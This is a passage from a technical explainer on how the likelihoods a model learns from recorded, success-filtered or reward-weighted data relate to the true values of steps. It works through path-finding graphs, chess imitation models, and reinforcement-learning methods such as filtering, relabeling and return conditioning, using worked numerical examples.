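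The training loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match each step's share of the training data. Giving probability to a step that works but never appears in that data would therefore raise the loss.

Wang and colleagues tested graphs of 100 to 500 nodes with models of one to six layers that represented each token with 120 numbers. In most cases, accuracy was much lower for pairs of nodes that the models could connect only by joining pieces of several training paths, and adding layers didn't solve the problem. In the one-layer models, the learned weights for reachable pairs absent from the training data were about the same as those for unreachable pairs.

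When no candidate meets both conditions, the highest scores go to nodes that meet one of them. Some of these are neighbours with no known route to the target. Others have a known route but no arrow to them from the current node, so choosing one means inventing an arrow. The GPT-2 model that wrote "Every yumpus is a rempus" to get out of a dead end may have done something similar, although it was a different model on a different task.

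The researchers also used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, and 24 of these are single towers. The only move from a tower is to take off the top block, so a path that enters one has to go back the way it came. The training paths never repeated an arrangement, so they never passed through a tower on the way to another target. Building a tower on the way wastes two moves, but the target is still reachable afterwards. With no limit on moves, Q* is therefore 1 for a step into a tower, although that step's share of the training data is 0. The model's weights followed the data and were noticeably lower for towers.

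### Training on rewards

The same group and two more colleagues then studied what changes when a model learns from success instead of recorded paths (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*). They compared three training methods on a random graph of 100 nodes, in which each possible arrow had a 15% chance of existing. The training data covered about a fifth of the reachable pairs, with ten random-walk paths for each pair. The model had one layer and one attention head.

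For supervised training, they proved that the best prediction is again the share of training steps, assuming the prediction depends only on the target and the current node. They also covered the case where a node and target never occur together in the data, in which any probabilities give the same training loss. When every recorded path succeeds, a dead end is such a case.

The second method, *policy gradient*, has the model generate its own paths and makes the successful ones more likely. With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, the loss is the same as in supervised training on the model's own correct paths. The probability of wrong steps on the training pairs fell towards zero, and training accuracy reached 100%.

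But the model also lost variety. Wang and colleagues drew 100 samples for each pair and counted the distinct correct paths. The count kept falling after accuracy peaked, until the model produced only one path per pair. Chance alone can cause this. If two steps are equally good and one happens to be sampled more often, training makes that step more likely, so it is sampled even more often, and the rewards don't correct the imbalance. Two steps that each start with a likelihood of 0.5 can end near 1 and 0, even though both have a Q* of 1. Here training on success moved the likelihoods further from the optimal values.

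A penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved more variety but lowered training accuracy. With this penalty, two steps that are equally likely to lead to success keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model.

The third method, *Q-learning*, trains the raw scores to be action values. Each update moves a step's score towards the immediate reward plus the best score available afterwards. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a step with no arrow. If training keeps covering every combination of target, current node and next node, the scores converge as follows.

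| Next node | Score |
|---|---|
| Has an arrow from the current node and can reach the target | 1 |
| Meets only one of these conditions | 0 |
| Meets neither | −1 |

Every correct next node gets a score of 1, however many there are, and in a dead end no node scores above 0. Applying softmax to these scores would hide both facts. With three correct nodes scoring 1 and the other 97 scoring 0, each correct node would get a probability of about 0.026.

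Q-learning also did significantly better than policy gradient on new pairs, but it needed rewards for individual steps. When the only reward was for completing a valid path, the learned action values for each target collapsed to a single number and accuracy fell almost to zero. These values depended only on the current node and the target, so they couldn't reflect an illegal jump earlier in the path, and an illegal jump to a node ended up with the same value as a legal step there.

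### Supervising several traces at once

A trainer can also choose to spread the probabilities. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) did this with CoT2, a method they introduced in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*. Like Coconut, CoT2 feeds vectors back into the model in place of written steps. Each vector is an average of the vocabulary's embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens), weighted by the model's next-token probabilities.

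To train it, Gozeten and colleagues choose B complete sequences of steps, or *traces*. The target probability for state g at step t is the share of those traces that are in g at that point:

αₜ(g) = (number of chosen traces in state g at step t) / B.

With one trace, this is ordinary training on a recorded solution. At the last step, all the target probability is on the correct answer. The formula has the same form as the counting result, but the chosen traces need not be successful. Training on ProsQA used every possible trace, so the target at step t covers all nodes that a solver can reach in t steps, including nodes on branches that never lead to the answer.

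Their arithmetic task shows how the targets can differ from the values. The model must put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list to get the smallest total that isn't negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. With all traces included, the running totals after the first number, 2 and −2, each get a target of 0.5. But the only final totals reachable from 2 are 7, −1, 5 and −3, so Q* is 0 for 2 and 1 for −2. After the second number, −3, −1, 1 and 3 each get a target of 0.25, though only −3 can still lead to the answer.

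The models learned to spread their probabilities in this way. On lists of four numbers, Gozeten and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when probability is more spread out. A one-layer model had entropies of 0.69, 1.37 and 1.96 at the first three steps, close to the 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 of an even spread over 2, 4 and 8 options. Entropy fell to 0.25 at the final step, where the model commits to an answer.

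The accuracies below are percentages for small models trained from scratch.

| Training | Signs task | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| CoT2, all traces | 98.94 | 93.37 |
| Coconut | 92.58 | 90.03 |
| One written trace | 84.92 | 68.50 |
| Answer only | 68.35 | 54.91 |

The most accurate method was the one whose intermediate targets ignore whether a state can still lead to the answer. A model can therefore track several candidates, as Coconut appears to do after its first latent thought, without next-step probabilities that rank them by value. But its embeddings must be large enough to represent those candidates. On the signs task with embeddings of 16 numbers, accuracy was 67.42% after training on eight traces and 55.27% after training on all sixteen. With 32 numbers, training on four, eight or sixteen traces gave about 99%.

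*Reasoning by Superposition* describes a similar change to Coconut itself, tested on two-layer models and ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps. At stage i of training, the target was a random node exactly i steps from the start, instead of the next node in the recorded solution. The best prediction therefore gave equal probability to all such nodes, whether or not they led to the answer. Accuracy was still nearly perfect, as with standard Coconut.

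Both kinds of training also produced latent thoughts that were more similar to the embeddings of nodes on the solution path than to those of other nodes at the same distance. In the modified version, the next-step targets were evenly spread, so they gave no reason for this preference. It may have come from training on the final answer, although *Reasoning by Superposition* leaves the explanation open, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut models rarely need their latent thoughts to answer ProsQA questions. The preference is still some evidence that a model's hidden states can favour promising nodes without the model being trained to predict them.

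## Demonstrators who are imitated rather than optimal

Every recorded solution in ProsQA reaches the right answer, but most text that language models learn from has no such guarantee. People make mistakes and give up, and a model that predicts them well also predicts their mistakes. The relationship between next-step likelihood and value then depends on which of the demonstrator's attempts are in the training data.

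### Three training sets

Suppose a model is trained on everything a demonstrator does on many puzzles, including the failures. If the model is calibrated, it reproduces the demonstrator's policy, mu, so the likelihood of a step is how often the demonstrator takes it, whether or not it leads to success. If the demonstrator walks into the same dead end nine times out of ten, the step into it has a likelihood of 0.9 and a Q* of 0. A likelihood can now exceed the expected optimal value, which it couldn't do when every recorded step was correct.

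A trainer can instead keep only the attempts that succeeded, which gives success-filtered data. Language model developers often sample many solutions from a model, discard the ones with wrong answers and train on the rest. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyzes this method, which goes by several names in different fields. When steps have deterministic results, every step in such data has a Q* of 1, because the rest of the recorded attempt shows a way to succeed from there. But the frequency of a correct step still depends on how often the demonstrator chose it.

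The data could also come only from an optimal demonstrator, who always takes a step with the highest available value. In that case, likelihood and Q* coincide if exactly one step can succeed.

| Training data | What a calibrated likelihood estimates |
|---|---|
| Everything the demonstrator did | How often the demonstrator takes the step |
| Only successful attempts | How often the demonstrator takes the step in attempts that go on to succeed |
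| Only optimal play | How often an optimal demonstrator takes the step |

### What filtering does to a likelihood

Bayes' rule gives an exact formula for success-filtered data. For a demonstrator in state s,

P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

The first factor on the right is mu(a|s). With binary success, the second is the demonstrator's action value and the denominator is the value of the state under the demonstrator's policy. So

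p(a | s, success) = mu(a|s) · Q_mu(s,a) / V_mu(s).

A model that fits the successful attempts perfectly learns the likelihood on the left side. This likelihood is the probability that the demonstrator takes the step, multiplied by the step's value and divided by a number that is the same for every step in the state. The value is the demonstrator's own probability of success after the step, which reflects any later mistakes, so it can be far below Q*.

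Suppose a demonstrator can choose step A or step B. It chooses A 90% of the time and then succeeds half the time. It chooses B 10% of the time and then always succeeds. In 100 attempts, A produces 45 successes and B 10, so V_mu is 0.55.

| Step | Raw likelihood | Q_mu | Filtered likelihood | Filtered ÷ raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 45/55 = 0.82 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10/55 = 0.18 | 1.82 |

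B is twice as good as A, but a model trained on the successes still prefers A by more than four to one. Filtering moved the likelihoods in the right direction without overcoming the habit. For B to come first in the filtered data, the demonstrator would have to choose it more than a third of the time. (Counting successful completions, as in the previous section, is the special case of a demonstrator who is equally likely to write any complete sequence of steps.)

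### Dividing out the habit

Dividing the filtered likelihood by the raw one removes mu and leaves Q_mu(s,a)/V_mu(s). In the example the ratios are 0.91 and 1.82, so B ranks first and is exactly twice as likely to succeed. A ratio above 1 means the step is more likely to succeed than the demonstrator's average step from that state.

The filtered likelihoods alone can't show whether A is common because it works or because the demonstrator likes it. A demonstrator who takes A 82% of the time and always succeeds after either step would produce the same 0.82 and 0.18. Comparing the filtered likelihoods with the raw model's distinguishes the two cases.

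*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) uses the same comparison to calculate how much credit a step deserves for an outcome. It divides the step's raw probability by its outcome-conditioned probability and subtracts the result from 1, which gives −0.10 for A and 0.45 for B. Multiplying each factor by the step's success rate gives the step's *advantage*, Q_mu − V_mu, which is −0.05 for A and 0.45 for B. The advantage is how much a step raises or lowers the chance of success.

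The ratio gives only relative value. If A succeeded 5% of the time and B 10%, V_mu would be 0.055, but every likelihood and ratio in the table would stay the same. Getting absolute values requires multiplying the ratios by V_mu, which can be estimated, for instance, from the share of unfiltered attempts from that state that succeeded. Since no Q_mu can exceed 1, V_mu can't exceed 1 divided by the largest ratio, which gives a ceiling of 0.55 here.

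When steps have deterministic results, one can also find V_mu by following a successful path to its end. The action value of a step is then the value of the state it leads to, so each ratio is the next state's value divided by the current state's. When these ratios are multiplied along the path, the intermediate values cancel, leaving 1/V_mu for the starting state. *GraphHCA* (2026) applies the identity to language-model agents in logarithmic form, where the credit for a step is the next state's score minus the current state's. In practice, errors in the two models accumulate over a long path.

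Even a single ratio can be hard to estimate. Suppose a demonstrator takes a step 30% of the time and succeeds after it 52% of the time, compared with 50% on average. The filtered likelihood is then 31.2%, so detecting that the step is better than average requires both models to be accurate to within about one percentage point.

A mixture of demonstrators causes a different problem. Suppose half are experts, who always take B and succeed 90% of the time, and half are novices, who always take A and succeed 30% of the time, but the choice between A and B makes no difference to either group. The ratios are 1.5 for B and 0.5 for A, so B looks three times as good. This is accurate as a forecast, because only experts take B, and for a model that continues in an expert's style after writing B. But a novice who copies the expert's first step gains nothing. Russo points out that with mixed demonstrators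 the state has to include the full history, since earlier steps carry information about who is acting. Including it makes the formula correct, but doesn't make the ratio a reliable guide to what a particular demonstrator should do.

### Filtering and retraining repeatedly

A model trained on successful attempts can generate new attempts, which a trainer can filter and train on again. If π_k is the policy after k rounds, each round applies the same identity:

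π_{k+1}(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · Q_k(s,a) / V_k(s).

Steps that do better than the current average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If A and B in the example keep their success rates of 0.5 and 1, the probability of A after k rounds is its original probability times 0.5^k, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

| Rounds | Probability of A | Probability of B | Overall success rate |
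|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

B's likelihood overtakes A's in the fourth round. By the tenth, B, the better step, has a much higher likelihood, but A's likelihood has become a worse estimate of its value. It is 0.01, although A still succeeds half the time.

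Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that this improvement is general. No state's value falls from one round to the next, and the values converge to those of the best policy that uses only steps the starting policy already takes. A step that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, however good it is. The starting policy must also have some chance of success from each state, because otherwise some states would have no successes to imitate.

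The proof assumes exact updates. So does an earlier proof for an equivalent method, in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021). With a finite sample, the successes may not include a rare good step, and the next model may learn never to take it. Russo showed that basic policy-gradient training is the same procedure with new attempts after every small update, so the loss of variety that Wang and colleagues saw in their path-finding models is a risk here too.

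Convergence can also be slow. Russo gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, with a demonstrator who chooses each half the time. One round of filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. By Brun and Sun's formula for one-step problems, it takes about 230 rounds for the probability of choosing the better option to reach 99%.

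Russo proved an identity that explains this. In each state, the relative gain from switching to the filtered policy for one step equals the variance of the action values under the demonstrator's choices, divided by the square of their mean. It also equals the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy moved. In the 90/10 example, all three are 0.074, and the success rate rises from 0.55 to 0.59. A trainer can therefore measure the gain from one round by comparing the action probabilities before and after filtering, without running the new model. The change can be small even when much more improvement is possible. If the demonstrator took B only once in a thousand attempts, filtering would raise the success rate by about 0.1%, although always taking B would nearly double it.

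### When the data mix several goals

These guarantees apply to a single goal. A popular method in robotics and game playing gets more from its data by *relabeling*, which treats an attempt that missed its goal but reached another as a successful example of reaching that other goal. The model then learns to predict actions given the outcome. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that this can make a policy worse, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

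The method has two steps. Relabeling first pools the attempts made for all goals, which averages their policies. Training on outcomes then multiplies this average policy by the action values for each goal, as in the filtering identity. The multiplication always improves on the average policy, but the average can be much worse than the original policy for a given goal.

For example, suppose action a reaches goal X 70% of the time and goal Y 30% of the time, while action b reaches Y 40% of the time and otherwise reaches neither goal. The demonstrator pursues each goal equally often and already plays optimally, always taking a for X and b for Y, so the pooled data contain a and b equally often. Among attempts that reached Y, a and b occur in the ratio 0.3 to 0.4, so the new policy for Y takes a 43% of the time. The success rate for Y drops from 0.40 to 0.36. After another round it is 0.33, and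 it keeps falling towards 0.30 because attempts at X keep adding a's to the pool.

In Eysenbach and colleagues' counterexample, with two tasks and a single decision, one round of training lowers the reward by about 13%. In another counterexample, with three actions and three tasks, repeated training finds the best policy for one task but makes performance on the other two worse than at the start.

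Their repair uses the ratio from earlier in this section. They train a second model to predict actions without the outcome as an input, then divide the outcome-conditioned probability by this model's probability. The result is proportional to the action value. They then multiply it by the original policy for the goal, rather than by the average. In the small example, the original policy for Y never takes a, so the repaired policy doesn't either. Eysenbach and colleagues' proof of convergence also requires discarding attempts whose probabilities differ greatly between the policies for the two goals, but they found this unnecessary in practice.

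The repair helped more when the data were more lopsided. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, it gave a median improvement of only 3%. The improvement was 149% when the data came from a demonstrator who took a random suboptimal action 95% of the time, and 62% when the goals were unevenly distributed. The original method probably did well on the standard tasks because their data were close to uniform.

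For a language model solving written problems, the question is part of the state, so attempts at different questions aren't pooled in this way. A trainer who keeps only answers to the question asked is in the single-goal case, where filtering is safe. Filtering stops being safe if the trainer relabels a wrong solution as a right answer to some other question.

### Chess players and their mistakes

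In chess, researchers can measure the gap between the moves people play and the moves that work. Online platforms record huge numbers of human games with the players' ratings, and engines such as Stockfish can estimate the value of any move.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks trained to predict human chess moves. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The networks matched the human move between 46% and 53% of the time, and each was most accurate for players near its own band. Stockfish, which played far better, matched 33% to 41%, and the strongest version of Leela, a neural-network engine, matched 46%. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting large mistakes. These results suggest that Maia has learned mu. It uses a separate output, rather than move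 likelihoods, to estimate the probability that the player to move will win.

A later version, Maia-2, is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's top prediction is a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They defined a blunder as a move that cuts the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. On these positions, the top prediction was the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at ratings from 1800 to 1999. The likelihoods changed with the rating of the player being imitated, while the optimal value of each move stayed the same because the position had not changed.

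Maia-2 still held information about good moves when it imitated weak players. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's hidden states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. Retraining only the final layer to output the best move raised accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The test used only positions where Maia-2 could already find the best move at a high setting, so the result doesn't measure its chess ability in general. But it does show that a network's hidden states can contain information that its move likelihoods don't reflect.

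*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the newest model in the family, matches human moves 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for the previous best system. Raising this match rate makes the model's likelihoods better predictions of human moves, including errors, but not better estimates of which moves win.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained one network on 256 million positions from human games to predict both a player's next move and the result if that player carries on as usual. For an optimal player, these outputs would match, because the player would always choose the move with the highest value. For ordinary players they often differ, and the researchers used the size of the difference to decide when to step in with a better move.

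They chose that move by its value under *human* play. Stockfish's top move may lead to a position that only an engine can handle, where Q* is high but Q for the human player is not. In simulations with few interventions, the human-value moves helped players of all ratings more than Stockfish's moves did. In a study with 20 people and 600 games, the interventions significantly improved the results of low- and mid-rated players, and helped high-rated players as much as Stockfish's did.

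### Training on best moves or on values

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) came close to testing whether the likelihoods would become good estimates of value if the demonstrator were nearly optimal. They took positions from human games, had Stockfish evaluate them, and trained the same type of network on three targets: Stockfish's best move, the value of the position, and the value of each legal move. The values are estimated chances of winning.

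The comparison used networks with 9 million parameters and data from a million games. The rank correlation measures how closely the network's ordering of all legal moves matches Stockfish's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the last column, the researchers trained each network on the same 40 million examples and had the networks play each other. Ratings are relative to the best-move network.

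| Training target | Puzzles solved | Best move found | Rank correlation | Rating, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 |

The network trained on move values had about 30 times as much data in the first three columns, because each position has many legal moves. Its lead over the position-value network disappears in the last column, so the extra data explains that lead. It doesn't explain why the best-move network was still far behind with almost as many examples as the position-value network. A lead of 264 rating points means winning roughly four points out of five.

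The rank correlations fit the distinction between likelihood and value. If three moves have winning chances of 71%, 70% and 5%, a perfect best-move predictor assigns them probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. Its training data don't distinguish the nearly equal second move from the terrible third one. Ruoss and colleagues thought this loss of information was the main cause of the gap, and suspected that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of it, but they didn't test this. Another possible cause is that the value networks evaluate every legal move separately before choosing, while the best-move network processes the position only once.

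Their strongest network, with 270 million parameters, learned move values and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reused all three kinds of network as baselines.

Leela provides a partial test of the suspicion about full distributions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela's move probabilities are trained on how often a search visited each move, and its value output on the results of games. When Monroe and colleagues had a recent Leela network play without search, it reached a rating of 2374 by choosing its most likely move and 2466 by choosing the move with the best predicted result. That gap of 92 points is much smaller than 264. But when Ruoss and colleagues made the same comparison with older networks, they found gaps of 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero, the system on which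 Leela is based. Training on a full distribution therefore doesn't reliably close the gap. In all three networks, choosing moves by value worked better than choosing them by likelihood, even though the demonstrator was a strong search program.

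## Rewards that come in degrees

Every outcome so far has been either right or wrong, but graders often give partial credit. A program may pass seven of its ten tests, and an essay may get 60 marks out of 100. Value is still the expected final reward, but it is no longer "the probability that this step is on a correct path", because a path can be partly correct. A grader could choose a pass mark and count everything above it as correct. But the probability of passing would ignore how far above or below the mark each outcome was, so two steps could have the same probability of passing and very different values.

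Suppose a solver can take step A, which always earns 0.5, or step B, which earns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A is the better step. The demonstrator takes each step half the time. In 100 attempts, 50 take A and earn 0.5, 20 take B and earn 1, and 30 take B and earn nothing. The likelihoods a model learns from these attempts depend on how the trainer uses the rewards.

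### Four ways to train on graded outcomes

A trainer can set a *threshold* and keep only the attempts whose reward reaches it. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the 50 attempts with A and the 20 lucky ones with B, so a model that fits them gives A a likelihood of 50/70, or 0.71. A threshold of 1 keeps only the 20 lucky attempts, and A's likelihood drops to 0.

*Reward weighting* counts every attempt in proportion to its reward. A's total is 50 × 0.5 = 25 and B's is 20 × 1 = 20, which gives likelihoods of 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B.

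*Exponential weighting* counts each attempt in proportion to exp(r/T), where r is the reward and T is a temperature that the trainer chooses. At a temperature of 0.2, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 get weights of 1, 12.2 and 148.4.

*Conditioning on a target return* means training the model with each attempt's total reward, called its return, as an extra input. After training, the user enters the return they want, and the model predicts the steps that went with that return in the data.

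| Method | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | Expected reward of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw data) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Threshold at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Reward weighting | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Exponential weighting, T = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Target return of 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Target return of 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The threshold of 0.5 works well here partly by luck. If A earned 0.49 instead, it would still be the better step, but its likelihood would fall from 0.71 to 0. The threshold of 1 raises the chance of a perfect score from 0.2 to 0.4 but lowers the average reward. Russo attributes failures of this kind to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the trainer's objective.

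Reward weighting extends the success-filtering identity to graded rewards. Štrupl and colleagues proved that, with positive rewards, it multiplies each step's probability by Q/V, where Q and V are now expected rewards. A's probability therefore rises by a factor of 0.5/0.45. Further rounds would raise it again, as with repeated filtering.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that ordinary fine-tuning is the special case in which every example has a reward of 1. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on expected reward when rewards are sparse. They tighten the bound by reweighting the examples and extend the method to data with quality scores.

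However, reward weighting depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward leaves A ahead of B by the same 0.1, but the likelihoods become 0.52 and 0.48. If some rewards are negative, the trainer has to add a constant to make the weights positive, which requires knowing how low the rewards can go. Štrupl and colleagues note that adding a constant can also slow convergence.

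### Why exponential weighting favours the gamble

Exponentials avoid the problem of negative rewards, because exp(r/T) is always positive. But an increase in reward near the top of the scale adds far more weight than the same increase near the bottom. At a temperature of 0.2, raising the reward from 0.5 to 1 adds 136 to an attempt's weight, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0 removes only 11. Step A always earns 0.5, while step B has a 40% chance of earning 1 and a 60% chance of earning 0. B's average weight is 60, the same as for a guaranteed reward of 0.82.

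Raising the temperature doesn't help much. A ranks first once the temperature exceeds about 1.23, but the weights are then so similar that its likelihood never rises above 0.505.

Štrupl and colleagues showed that a positive, increasing transformation of the rewards can change which policy is best, contrary to what some researchers had claimed. In their counterexample, one option always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise 0. The first has the higher expected reward, 1 against 2/3. Replacing each reward r with 3^r changes the averages to 3 and 11/3, so the second option becomes the better one. Their convergence proof therefore allows only linear transformations.

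A trainer may want the model to prefer the riskier step, B. If a solver can make two attempts and keep the better one, taking B twice earns 0.64 on average, while taking A twice still earns 0.5. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an exponential objective with a parameter that shifts it from the average reward towards the maximum, and sets it to be risk-seeking to encourage exploration. In the two-attempt case, a risk-seeking objective makes the more useful step more likely, but the likelihoods don't rank steps by the expected reward of a single attempt.

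### Control as inference

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out a theory behind exponential weighting. It adds a yes-or-no variable called "optimal" to each step and sets the probability of a yes to exp(r), where r is the step's reward. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, which can be ensured by subtracting the maximum reward from all of them. Choosing a step then means inferring which step the solver probably took, given that every step was optimal.

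The answer involves *soft values*, which are logarithms of the probability of an optimal outcome:

Q_soft(s,a) = log P(optimal | s, a) and V_soft(s) = log P(optimal | s).

These probabilities assume that the solver follows some prior policy. Levine uses a uniform one, but with mu in its place Bayes' rule gives

p(a | s, optimal) = mu(a|s) · exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)).

With a uniform prior, the step probabilities are a softmax of the soft action values. Levine shows that, when steps have deterministic results, this policy maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. Dividing the rewards by a temperature controls the size of the bonus.

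In the example, subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 0.2 gives −5, −2.5 and 0. The corresponding probabilities of "optimal" are 0.007, 0.08 and 1. Step A therefore has a probability of 0.08, and B has 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.007, or about 0.40. Exponential weighting treats a guaranteed reward of 0.5 as worth no more than an 8% chance of a reward of 1.

Exponentiated soft value is exactly a success probability in the special case of binary success, where a successful outcome has a reward of 0 and a failed one has a reward of minus infinity. The exponentials of these rewards are 1 and 0, so "optimal" just means "successful", exp(Q_soft) is the probability of success after the step, and the formula above becomes the success-filtering identity. With rewards of 1 and 0 instead, the match is only approximate at any temperature above zero. At a temperature of 0.2, for example, a guaranteed failure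 still counts as 0.007 of a success.

Even in this special case, exp(Q_soft) is the probability that the *prior* policy succeeds. In Tom's shortened puzzle, a solver that chooses at random succeeds half the time after terpus and a quarter of the time from the start, so exp(Q_soft) is 0.5 for terpus. The inferred likelihood of terpus is 0.5 × 0.5/0.25 = 1, and its Q* is also 1.

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), had reached similar formulas from a problem about costs. A system moves from state i to state j with default probability p(j|i). A controller can change these probabilities, but pays more the further they move from the defaults, as measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. Let v(j) be the lowest expected total cost from state j onwards, and let z(j) = exp(−v(j)). The best next-step probabilities are then proportional to p(j|i) · z(j), and

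z(i) = exp(−q(i)) · Σⱼ p(j|i) · z(j),

where q(i) is the cost of being in state i. This equation is linear in z, which makes it much easier to solve than the usual equations for optimal value. If ordinary states cost nothing and dead ends cost infinitely much, z(i) is the probability of reaching the goal by following the defaults.

Todorov also showed that giving every step the same penalty recovers the shortest paths as the penalty grows. With a penalty of 5 per step, a path one step longer gets only e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, times the weight. Similarly, in ProsQA's recorded solutions, the detour through gerpus has a share of 0 even though it reaches the answer.

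### Luck and later choices

Levine explains that this kind of inference favors risky choices because assuming that the outcome was optimal changes the probabilities of everything that led to it, including chance events. In the exponentially weighted data, attempts that earned 1 make up 99% of B's weight, even though B earns 1 only 40% of the time. The resulting policy would make sense if the solver could influence those chance events.

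Sometimes the result of a step depends on the solver's own later steps. Suppose this is true of B, and 40% of the demonstrator's continuations after B are good. Training on the weighted data makes those good continuations more likely too. The new policy would then earn a reward of 1 about 99% of the time after B, so it would be right to prefer B.

Written reasoning seems to fit this description, since taking a step just adds it to the text. But if the model can't tell which continuation after B is good, and can guess correctly at most 40% of the time, reweighting the data won't improve its guesses. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) likewise counts missing information as a source of randomness.

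Levine's correction keeps the probabilities of chance events fixed, so the solver can change only its own choices. The weights are then exponentials of the *expected* reward, exp(0.5/0.2) for A and exp(0.4/0.2) for B, and the likelihoods become 0.62 and 0.38, which ranks the steps correctly. But no single attempt with B earns 0.4, so the trainer has to average over many attempts before weighting any of them, and that average is already an estimate of B's value.

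Calling these exponentials the probability that a step is optimal can also mislead. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, consider a solver who knows the reward of every option except one. In a version with ten options, the first has a reward of 1, the second has a reward that is always 2 or always −2, with equal probability, and the other eight have rewards slightly below 1. The second option has a 50% chance of being the best, and the last eight have no chance. But weighting by the exponential of expected reward, at a temperature of 1, gives the second option a probability of about 4% and the last eight a combined probability of about 85%. These weights therefore differ from the credence that a step is best, which equalled the likelihood in the single-path case.

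### Asking for a high return

Conditioning on a target return avoids choosing weights. The idea, as *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) explains, is that an attempt with a mediocre result is still a good example of how to get that result. A model can therefore learn from every attempt, and the user can ask it for a high return afterwards.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out the conditions under which this succeeds. With unlimited data, a model asked for return g learns

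p(a | s, g) = mu(a|s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

which is the filtering identity with "earned exactly g" as the definition of success. They proved that the policy's expected return falls short of the target by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the largest probability that a step has an unexpected result, and α is the share of attempts in the data that reach the target. The user must also lower the target by the reward the policy has already earned. The policy is optimal if steps never have unexpected results, the target is V*, and some recorded attempts reach it.

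Small amounts of randomness weaken the guarantee quickly. With ten steps, a reward of at most 1 per step, and a target that one attempt in ten reaches, the bound is 1.2 if ε is 0.001. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 12, which is more than the maximum total reward of 10.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed with small examples that these losses can occur. In one, a safe option gives a return of 0.99, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a return of 1 always gambles, so its average return is 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would fix this, but the user would have to know that 0.99 is the right target.

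In another example, no target makes the model prefer the better option, because the demonstrator usually picks the worse one. The good option succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, but the demonstrator takes the bad one nine times as often. Both options therefore produce the same number of successes on average, and a model asked for success chooses each half the time. Filtering can have the same problem.

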